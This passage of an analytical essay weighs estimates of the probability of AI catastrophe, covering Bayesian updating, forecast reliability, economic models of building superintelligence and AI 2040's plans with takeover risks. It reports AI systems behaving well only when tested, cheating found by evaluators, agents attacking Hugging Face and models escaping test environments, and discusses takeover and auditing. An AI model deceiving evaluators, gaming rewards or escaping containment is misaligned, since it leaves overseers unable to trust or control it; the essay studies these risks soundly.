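| 100%, because it always can | 1.11 | 21.7% |

The low score is good news if the model can't recognize tests, but it is almost no evidence if the model usually can. A low score is a reason for suspicion only if a misaligned model would score lower than an aligned one, and even then the effect here is small. People who distrust the improvement are right to discount it, but most of them have no grounds for treating it as bad news. Evaluators could learn more by comparing a model's behavior when it thinks it is being tested with its behavior when it doesn't.

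A similar dispute arose over GPT-4. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute should have become more hopeful when GPT-4 turned out to follow instructions and moral constraints fairly well. A pessimist can answer that weak systems were always likely to behave well, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. That is fair if the pessimist expected good behavior beforehand. But if bad behavior would have made the pessimist more worried, good behavior must be at least slightly reassuring. Carlsmith once heard someone say they would accept evidence as a reason for concern, but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort, which is inconsistent with Bayes' rule.

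#### No catastrophe so far

The lack of a disaster is weak evidence of safety. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares two theories about sending weapons to Ukraine. In one, each new type of weapon carries a 2% chance that Russia will use a nuclear weapon, and in the other there is no such danger. If the two start out equally likely, the dangerous theory still has a probability of 48.5% after three new weapons and no nuclear attack. Similarly, five years without a catastrophe would lower the probability of a theory that gives AI a 4% chance of catastrophe each year from 50% to about 45%. They wouldn't lower the probability of a theory in which all the danger comes after superintelligence arrives.

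Robins thinks that people shouldn't update even this much, because nobody could look back on their own extinction. Even if this is right, the argument doesn't apply to smaller disasters, which leave many survivors to notice them. A long period of widespread AI use without such disasters would be better evidence of safety than our survival alone.

#### Willingness to slow down

Some concerned experts in the 2023 debate lowered their estimates when governments and the public began to pay attention to AI risk, and the incidents of 2026 brought much more attention. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that members of Congress demanded urgent action after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Robins reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a July statement asking the US government to help pace development. He also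 notes that in June the Trump administration temporarily restricted access to two of Anthropic's models, fearing that foreign adversaries would use them in cyberattacks.

None of this has yet shown that governments can slow AI down when it matters. The White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but decided not to publish it, so outsiders can't judge how strict it is. Christiano worries that holding back a very powerful system would be dangerous even for a willing developer, because security at the leading companies is weak enough that someone might steal it. Still, he hopes the risk of catastrophe is below 50% because governments may intervene, so he evidently thinks their response could make a substantial difference.

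The same incident can provide evidence for both raising and lowering an estimate. If the attack on Hugging Face was 1.5 times as likely in worlds headed for catastrophe as in other worlds, and the response to it only 0.7 times as likely, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.05, and an estimate of 10% should rise to about 10.4%.

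## Whether the numbers can be trusted and what they can decide

Bayes' rule gives the size of a revision, but nobody can currently show whether 10% was a sensible place to start. Even so, some decisions come out the same over a wide range of estimates, so critics who conclude that governments should ignore p(doom) altogether go too far. For example, spending 1% of GDP a year on making AI safer looks worthwhile whether the risk is 1% or 30%. Whether to build superintelligence at all is a harder question, and the answer depends at least as much on what people value as on the probability. In three models of that choice, the highest acceptable risk ranges from 0.28% to 97%.

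### Why the estimates are so uncertain

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so a forecaster has to use a broader class of events, which may not be similar enough. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) lists some classes that people have tried, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Every forecast involves a choice like this, but the choice matters far more for AI. In 2015, a forecaster could treat Greece's possible exit from the euro as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement, and get somewhat different numbers. For AI, the estimate is near certainty if the class is species, since nearly all that ever lived are extinct, and close to zero if the class is new technologies, since none has ever wiped out humanity.

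Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from very large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts, using the relationship between size and frequency. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. AI researchers have no comparable theory. Some forecasts of when AGI will arrive assume that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it is irrelevant to whether people would lose control of AGI.

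A good record on ordinary questions is little evidence that a forecaster can estimate the probability of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never reports less than 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart would take around 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, and around a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration.

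That conclusion is too strong, because the calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, most of the random variation cancels out and about 100,000 forecasts are enough, or about 1,000 if all the questions are about events with a probability below 1%. A simpler check is to count how many of the events a forecaster considers unlikely actually happen. If she correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, about three should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. This check could show whether she exaggerates the probability of rare events in general, but not whether she exaggerates the probability of AI catastrophe.

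Every estimate also leaves out some scenarios. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.1%, but the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the risk is 5%. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%, and most of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. She can't get the 10% or the 5% from the model itself, so even a careful calculation may depend mostly on two guesses.

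The outcome also depends on how people respond to the forecast. If a forecast of 20% frightens governments into action and the risk falls to 5%, the forecast was useful, but it will look too high. With an asteroid, we can at least state what the risk would be if nobody acted. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no such baseline, because companies have to make their systems fairly controllable to sell them. The reader thought this made probabilities useless, but the lack of a baseline seems a better reason for forecasters to state which policies they are assuming, as Christiano did in 2023.

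Finally, the people who give these numbers are under social pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the AI safety community. They also think that people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, though this fits poorly with the superforecasters' low estimates in 2022. A forecaster rewarded for predicting what others will say can also start from the last tournament's published medians and adjust them slightly, so agreement could grow without any new evidence.

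Pressure can also push estimates down, such as among people whose careers depend on AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately set these downward pressures aside, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political view, but it gives no reason to think the true risk is lower.

### The case against using them

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. She can point to past cases (induction), derive the number from a theory (deduction), or ask the skeptic to trust her judgment (a subjective estimate). They think AI risk has no past cases or theory to draw on, and that judgment deserves trust only if it has been accurate on similar questions. In their view, the reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament were the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One was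 that AI might accidentally wipe us out by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

They object to using such forecasts in government because a democracy owes people an explanation when it restricts what they do. A company that has to stop releasing its models openly could reasonably ask where the 10% came from, and nobody could give it a good answer. They don't object to the forecasts as research or as a guide for private companies.

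They also worry about officials multiplying these probabilities by the size of the loss. Pascal argued that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Similarly, if extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, preventing it becomes the top priority at any probability above zero, and the estimate no longer matters. Even a 1% chance of billions of deaths could seem to justify stopping AI development.

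Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what people are trying to achieve when they exchange estimates of p(doom). He points out that people often make predictions to pass the time, attract attention or build a reputation. Even a sincere and accurate forecast may not help anyone decide what to do. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe maker who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not ask what form that computing would take. Even a perfect forecast would have left the company unprepared for laptops and game consoles. A government with a correct p(doom) of 10% would likewise not know what to prevent.

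Hinton seems to agree with much of this. He called such estimates wild guesses and added that people are "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios. He also told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

### Which objections survive

A government can't avoid acting on some estimate. If it leaves AI companies alone, it is treating the risk as low enough to tolerate, and if it refuses to state a number, nobody can question that judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter where they published the essay, replied that if we know too little to say that the risk justifies restrictions, we may also know too little to say that restrictions would make things worse.

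Giving a number can also reveal disagreements that words hide. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who would reserve that label for someone whose p(doom) was about a thousand times lower, use her remark to show that people interpret the same number in very different ways. But if Khan had only said that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed how much her view differed from theirs.

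Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, also argues that probabilities are useful because they let us track who predicts AI progress accurately. This is a good reason to collect forecasts of progress, but a weaker reason to collect forecasts of extinction, because in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had no clear connection to people's views of long-run risk.

Someone who finds a single number too precise can report a range, as Bates did by publishing the whole spread of results from his simulation. Reporting 1% to 30% is more honest than reporting only 10%. But the ends of the range are also judgments, so giving a range doesn't justify the estimate.

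That demand is the strongest objection. No one can currently show a reasonable skeptic that the risk is 10% and not 2%, so a policy that makes sense at only one of those figures has a weak basis. Harford's complaint is also sound. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends asking conditional questions, such as how the risk would change under a particular policy, because a 20% estimate alone doesn't show whether any action would help. It also notes that defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. The comparison with Pascal's wager is weaker, at least for estimates of 1% or more, since governments routinely spend money to prevent much less likely disasters.

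A commenter on AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests first working out the probability at which a decision would change. The forecaster then only has to judge whether the risk is above or below that threshold, which is often much easier than giving a figure.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculated such a threshold for the decision to build advanced AI. In his model, AI raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year, but it carries a one-time risk of killing everyone as soon as people start using it. Society should take the gamble if average well-being, counting death as zero, is higher with AI than without it.

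The answer depends mostly on how much extra consumption is worth to people who are already rich. Economists describe this with a number called risk aversion. If it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling.

Jones sets the ceiling using the value that Americans place on their lives. This is about $250,000 for a year of life, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If c is consumption and today's American average is 1, then with a risk aversion of 2 the well-being from a year of life is

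u(c) = 7 - 1/c

A year of life is worth 6 today and could never be worth more than 7, so infinite wealth would raise its value by at most a sixth, while extinction would eliminate all of it.

To add up well-being over the years, Jones discounts the future by 1% a year and assumes that 1% of people die each year, for a total rate of 2%. The constant 7 then adds up to 7 / 0.02, or 350. The subtracted 1/c term shrinks as consumption grows, so it adds up to 1 / (0.02 + 0.02), or 25, without AI and 1 / (0.02 + 0.10), or 8.3, with AI. Total well-being is therefore 325 without AI and 341.7 if AI goes well. The gamble is worth taking only if the chance of survival is more than 325 / 341.7, so the risk of extinction must be below 4.9%.

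| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk if AI only raises growth | If AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The right-hand column is much higher because extra years of life don't run into the ceiling the way extra consumption does. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and has a risk aversion of 2 should oppose building AI if it would only make people richer, but support it if it would also double their life expectancy.

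When an estimate is close to a threshold, a small error can change the decision. In another version of the model, the risk continues for as long as people use the AI. With a risk aversion of 1 and a 1% risk of extinction each year, society should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, society shouldn't use the AI at all.

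Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would find the chance of extinction worse, so they would accept less risk. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

### Growiec and Prettner's four-part estimate

Growiec and Prettner divide p(doom) into four probabilities. The first, p1, is the chance that transformative AI arrives, and p2 is the chance that it then takes over the important decisions, whether by force or because people hand them over. The chance that its goals are misaligned from the start is p3. Even if they are well aligned at first, they may later turn out to be wrong in some way, and p4 is the chance that the AI can't correct them. This gives two routes to catastrophe:

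p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 - p3) × p4

If all four probabilities are 50%, the first route has a probability of 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. If transformative AI is instead certain to arrive and has an 80% chance of taking over, and p3 and p4 are 10% each, the total is similar, at about 15%. But the chance that a well-aligned AI runs a vastly richer economy is about 6% in the first case and 65% in the second. Two people with nearly the same p(doom) could therefore have good reasons to disagree about whether to build transformative AI, which supports Harford's point that a single number leaves out much of what a decision requires.

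Growiec and Prettner then ask what risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept if AI raised growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, the planner would accept a risk of 0.28%. (One passage of the paper gives 0.0028%, apparently a misprint.) The acceptable risk is 45% with a risk aversion of 1 and about 0.001% with a risk aversion of 2.

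These thresholds fall much faster than Jones's as risk aversion rises, mainly because of how Growiec and Prettner's model values life. The model sets well-being to zero at the subsistence level, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's value of life and changing nothing else raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. If people's ordinary choices about risk and money are any indication, 0.28% is therefore a poor guide to the risk they would accept.

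The same paper finds that, with a risk aversion of 1, a planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at 30% growth consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, so the sacrifice delays each level of wealth by about that long.

### Bostrom's case for not waiting long

Delay also risks lives. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence that cured disease and aging might prevent most of these deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

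He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If x is the risk that it immediately kills everyone, launching it now raises life expectancy when (1 - x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

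Bostrom also considers delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 30% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it by three percentage points. The average person has a 2.5% chance of dying in that year, but some of those who die would have been killed by the launch anyway, so waiting is worthwhile. As the risk falls, each further year of research lowers it by less, and in his basic model waiting stops being worthwhile at about 19%. Someone facing a 30% risk should therefore wait about four and a half years, while someone facing a 1% risk should launch immediately.

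Other assumptions can reverse the advice. If safety research makes no progress and people discount future years at 3%, the best choice in the model is never to launch if the risk is 50% or more. In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom favors developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

All of this counts only the interests of people alive today. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people also care about future generations, and that few would accept even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. One reply in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that voters and governments already give little weight to people not yet conceived.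 That is probably true, but it doesn't answer the point about consent. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or company heads to make the decision, and say these people may be unusually willing to take risks.

Giving weight to future generations could change the result completely. Bostrom notes that he found in earlier work that, on that view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

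### Decisions at 1% and at 30%

Whether to spend a lot more on safety is an easier question. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that US policymakers value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spending 1% of GDP every year for 20 years would cost less than $20,000 per person, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 0.2 percentage points. That reduction is a fifth of a 1% risk, or less than a hundredth of a 30% risk.

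Jones's full model supports spending at least 1% of GDP in most of the cases he considers, even with no weight on future generations. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The main doubt is whether the spending would reduce the risk by enough. 1% of US GDP is around $300 billion a year, and safety researchers might struggle to use that much well. The probability does matter if it is very low. For someone who puts the risk at 0.01%, removing it entirely is worth only $1,000 per person.

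The decision to build is much more sensitive, both to the probability and to the choice of model:

| Decision | At 1% | At 30% | Answer changes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 1% of GDP a year on safety, if this cuts the risk by a quarter | Spend | Spend | 0.8% |
| Build AI or never build it (Jones, risk aversion of 2) | Build | Don't build | 4.9% |
| The same, if AI also halves the death rate | Build | Don't build | 29% |
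| Build AI or never build it (Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion of 1.5) | Don't build | Don't build | 0.28% |
| Build AI or never build it (Bostrom) | Build | Build | 97% |
| Launch now or wait, if the risk falls by a tenth each year (Bostrom) | Launch | Wait 4.5 years | 19% |

A person's p(doom) could rise from 5% to 18% without changing any answer in this table. But at 10%, she would get opposite answers from Jones's model about whether to build AI, depending on whether she expects AI to lengthen people's lives. People in her position would probably learn more by working out what they expect from a good outcome, and whose interests count, than by trying to make their p(doom) more precise.

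## Conditions for avoiding catastrophe

Estimates for particular plans can show how much people's choices about AI matter, which a single p(doom) can't because it averages over everything people might do. Eli Lifland, the forecaster who gave 30% when he reviewed Carlsmith's argument, puts the chance of an AI takeover at 75% if companies race to build superintelligence, and at 28% if the United States and China agree to slow down and can check on each other. Some people expect that modest precautions and some luck might be enough for survival, while others think the only safe course for now is not to build superintelligence at all.

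### The risk under each plan

Lifland made these estimates for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that came out in July 2026. Its six authors, who include Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt, recommend a plan and describe year by year how it might succeed. They say plainly that they don't expect it to happen. In the scenario, the US has to choose a plan in 2029:

- Plan D is a race at close to full speed, in which companies spend at least 1% of their resources on safety.
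- In Plan C, the leading company uses up some of its lead on safety work, without any new regulation.
- Plan C+ buys more time through domestic regulation and measures such as export controls.
- In Plan B, the US sabotages China's AI program and spends the extra lead on safety.
- Plan A, which the authors recommend, is a verified deal to slow down. Companies also have to publish nearly all of their AI research.
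- Plan S halts progress at the frontier for at least a few years.

Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, sets Lifland's estimates beside the odds that five of the authors gave to each plan actually happening. The last column below multiplies the risk by the middle of the authors' range:

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Risk of takeover | Odds of the plan | Contribution to the total |
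|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, race | 1 year | 75% | 25–50% | 28.1 points |
| C, burn the lead | 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% | 9.0 points |
| C+, domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% | 9.1 points |
| B, sabotage | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% | 5.8 points |
| A, verified slowdown | 6 years | 28% | 3–15% | 2.5 points |

The contributions add up to 54.5 percentage points, and the midpoints of the ranges add up to 89.5%, so the risk given that one of these five plans happens is 54.5 / 89.5, or about 61%. The other 10.5% covers everything else, including Plan S, for which Lifland gave no estimate. The overall risk would be 54.5% if all of those other futures were safe and 65% if they all ended in takeover.

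The 61% figure combines Lifland's risks with other people's odds, and no author gave it as an estimate. It leaves out anything that goes wrong before 2029, when each plan is assumed to start. Lifland said he was "very much not confident" in the exact figures, although he was confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. Kokotajlo seems more hopeful about Plan A. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) wrote up, he put the risk of total catastrophe under that plan at roughly 15%.

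The total risk is not very sensitive to the odds of the plans. Taking the highest odds in the authors' ranges for the four slower plans and the lowest for a race gives 56%, and doing the opposite gives 67%. To arrive at a much lower total, a person would have to disagree about the risk within each plan, and many people would. The authors are far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%. If someone thinks that even a race carries only a 5% risk, no other plan can lower the risk by more than five percentage points.

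Under Lifland's estimates, moving ten percentage points of probability from a race to Plan A lowers the risk by 4.7 points, while moving the same amount from a race to Plan C lowers it by only 1.5. But a race is the most likely future, so turning every race into Plan C would lower the risk by 5.6 points, slightly more than the ten-point shift to Plan A. A small improvement in a likely future can therefore reduce the risk about as much as a large improvement in an unlikely one.

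The extra time can't explain all the differences. Plan C takes only about five weeks longer than a race, yet Lifland estimates that its risk is 15 percentage points lower. He must think it matters a lot whether the leading company is willing to use its lead to work on safety when the most dangerous systems are almost ready.

### Five conditions people often name

#### Alignment that works on more capable systems

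Almost everyone who expects people to build superintelligence agrees that alignment has to work on systems more capable than their overseers. It is much less clear how anyone would know that it works, since a misaligned system might behave well only during testing. Kokotajlo points out that developers might then notice the failure only when it was too late to fix.

Anthropic has described a process for learning from repeated attempts at alignment. Researchers audit a model in several ways during training, and if they find signs of misalignment, they go back to an earlier version and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment doesn't seem tractable. This process gives a fairly clear sign of failure, but passing the audits only means that the model looks aligned to its auditors. A better test would be to plant flaws in models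 and see whether auditors who don't know about them can find them, even as the models become more capable than the auditors. This test still wouldn't cover flaws that nobody thought to plant.

#### Enough time

Kokotajlo thinks a few months won't be enough to solve alignment, because developers will probably have to stop and redo some of their work several times on the way to superintelligence. He doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers alone. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed could finish within a few years, if humans managed to build them first.

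A rule that development waits for evidence of safety would be more convincing evidence that this condition is met than any fixed number of years, since nobody knows how long the work will take. Plan A includes such a rule. In its scenario, developers pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, and the pause can continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved. A company that depends on its lead can't promise this. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead to use.

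#### An agreement that others can check

The AI Futures Project says its plan needs a deal between the US and China, but doesn't assume that they trust each other. Each side would declare its chips, let inspectors into its data centers and install devices that detect new training runs. According to Kokotajlo, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centers that governments can find, and the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

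In the scenario, each country becomes confident within a year that the other isn't hiding more than about 1% of AI computing power. *Introducing Plan A*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, similarly puts the share of existing chips that inspectors could track at 98.5%. By the scenario's own figures, even 1% of the world's computing power would be equivalent to about 2.8 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. A secret project of that size would fall behind the public ones, as Kokotajlo says, but it might still produce dangerous AI if researchers found ways to train powerful systems with much less computing power. The plan therefore steers progress towards larger data centers rather than better algorithms, because governments can switch off a data center but can't make people forget an algorithm.

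#### Protection from theft

Security matters most when safety depends on one company's lead, because a rival can erase that lead by stealing the company's model. Christiano therefore worries about companies holding back very powerful systems that they can't protect. Under Plan A, companies publish their research, so there would be little reason to steal ideas, but someone could still steal a finished model and run it outside the inspected data centers.

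A company could test its security by inviting a team with the skills and budget of a state intelligence agency to try to steal a model. It would also have to make sure that the model couldn't copy itself to outside computers. It shouldn't assume this, because models broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026.

#### Institutions that act on warnings

Nate Soares's hopes for Plan A depend mostly on this condition. In remarks quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares says that people using AI to work on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers, but that the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop, if they are competent enough to heed it.

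The best sign that institutions can do this would be a government or company giving up something valuable because of a warning, before any disaster. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports a delay at Anthropic that may be a small example. Governments are less encouraging. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes political institutions as very slow. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that Washington is losing patience with the heads of AI companies, who are becoming a political liability. These executives may therefore struggle to persuade the government of the danger, even though they have the best view of it.

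### Modest measures and some luck

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that humanity might achieve "success without dignity". He gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on the problem barely grew in size or influence and made no surprising discoveries.

In his story, developers first train AI systems of roughly human ability, mostly on human writing and then with rewards from human judges. If the systems have few chances to earn rewards by deceiving the judges, they may simply learn to do what the judges intend. Some fairly simple precautions could help, such as training other AI systems to look for signs of danger, or trying to provoke bad behavior and train it away.

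Someone else might still build a dangerous system, so the second part of the story is about how people use the safe ones. They could run many copies, use them to improve security and monitoring, and push for standards that keep dangerous systems rare. This would become easier as the number of safe systems grew. Karnofsky expects the process to be messy, with careless companies and rules that people can get around. These flawed measures could still prevent a catastrophe, just as a bed net with large holes can still prevent malaria.

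Some of the lucky circumstances Karnofsky hoped for no longer hold. In 2023, developers trained their best models mostly on human writing and only a little by reward. He guessed that this would get worse, and it did, as companies came to rely on rewards to teach models to reason and act as agents. The cheating that evaluators found in 2026 counts against his hope for this kind of training, though the large differences between companies suggest that ordinary precautions help.

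One reader objected that inventors of revolutionary technologies have almost never shown much foresight about the consequences, and gave social media as an example. On this view, a good outcome requires people to do unusually well, not just avoid bad luck. Karnofsky replied in advance to several other objections that he thought each was less than 50% likely to be right. But at least one of several such objections can still be likely to be right. If three independent objections each had a 40% chance of being right, and any one of them would make modest measures insufficient, those measures would be enough only 0.6^3, or about 22%, of the time.

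Both this and Lifland's 25% chance of getting through a race are consistent with Karnofsky's claim, which was only that the chance was above 10%, even though Lifland sounds more pessimistic. Karnofsky was mostly answering people who thought success was close to impossible unless the world took AI much more seriously.

### Not building superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares think it is close to impossible. They think the only condition that matters at present is that nobody builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from their Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a full draft treaty that would hold until people can develop superintelligence safely. It concedes that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the treaty would be costly for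 industry and financial markets, but argues that a race to build superintelligence would be worse.

Researchers at the institute also want governments to prepare an "off switch", meaning the ability to monitor AI development and stop it if necessary. This is an easier first step than the treaty because governments could build it before they agree on how dangerous AI is, and it would be useful against terrorists even if alignment turned out to be easy.

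The authors of *AI 2040* are sympathetic to a halt, but they worry that the agreement would eventually break down. By then the world might have many more chips, and a new race would go even faster. Suppose a halt that lasts gives a 95% chance of avoiding takeover, and one that collapses leaves us with Lifland's 25% for a race. If h is the chance that the halt lasts, it beats the 72% he gives Plan A when

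0.95h + 0.25(1 - h) > 0.72

This requires h above about 67%. Soares would reject the 72%. If Plan A had only a 25% chance of working, a halt would be the better choice however likely it was to collapse, because even a collapse would leave us no worse off. A faster race afterwards would raise the required h somewhat in both cases. The choice between the two plans therefore depends mostly on how hard alignment is and how long governments can keep an agreement.

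Other people fear that a halt would last too long. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers this unlikely, because people won't forget about a technology with such large benefits. She also thinks that too little regulation would do far more harm than too much. Her first point is persuasive, but it should also worry supporters of a halt, because the same benefits could tempt somebody to start again too soon.

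### Slowing down without stopping

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help pace AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive similarly called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, having democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls.

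Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Amodei still opposes a pause because he considers it infeasible and because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

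If companies go through five models between automated coding and AI able to take over, and wait before using each one, the waits would add up to roughly 300 to 450 days. The one-year race in Lifland's table would then take about two years. That is longer than he gives Plan C+, which Amodei's proposals otherwise resemble, but much shorter than the six years of Plan A. A fixed wait also ends on schedule, whether or not researchers have solved anything, and its value depends on whether the government would use its power to block a model.

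David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let the leading companies shape rules that protect them from competitors. He also said "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rely more on companies' liability for the harm their products do than on government approval. Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but a much weaker reason to prevent a catastrophe, since a company can't pay out more than it is worth and nobody could sue after human extinction.

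Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. This is a good reason to have somebody else write and enforce the rules, but not much of a reason to think they are unnecessary.

Mowshowitz (2026), who is more worried than Amodei, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without arguing that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei does write that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he would be more convincing if he said what evidence would change his mind.

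#### Whether careful companies should stop first

If governments don't act, companies and their employees have to decide whether to stop on their own. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, opposes a policy he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". He would first work for a global pause. If that fails, he wants careful companies to be in the lead so that they can spend the last months before superintelligence on alignment, which they couldn't do if they had already left the race.

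If careful companies stopped, and every future with Plan C became a race as a result, the risk would rise by about 2.3 points on Lifland's numbers (a 15% chance of Plan C times 15 points of added risk). To offset this, the companies' example would have to move about 4.8 points of probability from a race to Plan A, raising the odds of Plan A from 9% to nearly 14%. Alexander thinks the effect would be tiny, but someone who expected a dramatic gesture by a leading company to change world politics could reasonably disagree.

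Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a way to reduce what a company loses by pausing unilaterally. The company would stop work on more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if others didn't follow. It would lose some of its lead but could still return to Plan C. The main difficulty is deciding when the attempt has failed, because rivals may say they are slowing down while they carry on. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects more fundamentally that staying ahead in order to use the lead well amounts to racing. A rival that sees a careful company accelerate can't know that the company plans to stop at the end.

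### Whether a few conditions decide the outcome

None of the five conditions is strictly necessary for survival. Lifland gives a 25% chance of avoiding takeover even in a race with no international agreement and very little time, and alignment isn't necessary if nobody ever builds superintelligence. It does seem necessary that people either don't build AI that could take over or build only AI that won't, but that just means there is no takeover. If the five conditions did decide whether we survive, people could spend less time on p(doom) and more on meeting them.

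Some conditions may still be necessary if alignment is hard. Suppose the 25% of races that end well are exactly the cases where alignment is so easy that any plan would work. A race then fails in all of the other 75%. Plan A avoids takeover in 72% of all cases, so it must succeed in 63% of the hard ones (47 out of 75), while Plan C succeeds in only 20% of them. Different views on how likely alignment is to be easy would explain much of the disagreement. Karnofsky thinks there is a fair chance that it is easy, in which case agreements and extra years are useful but not essential, while Yudkowsky and Soares think there is almost no chance.

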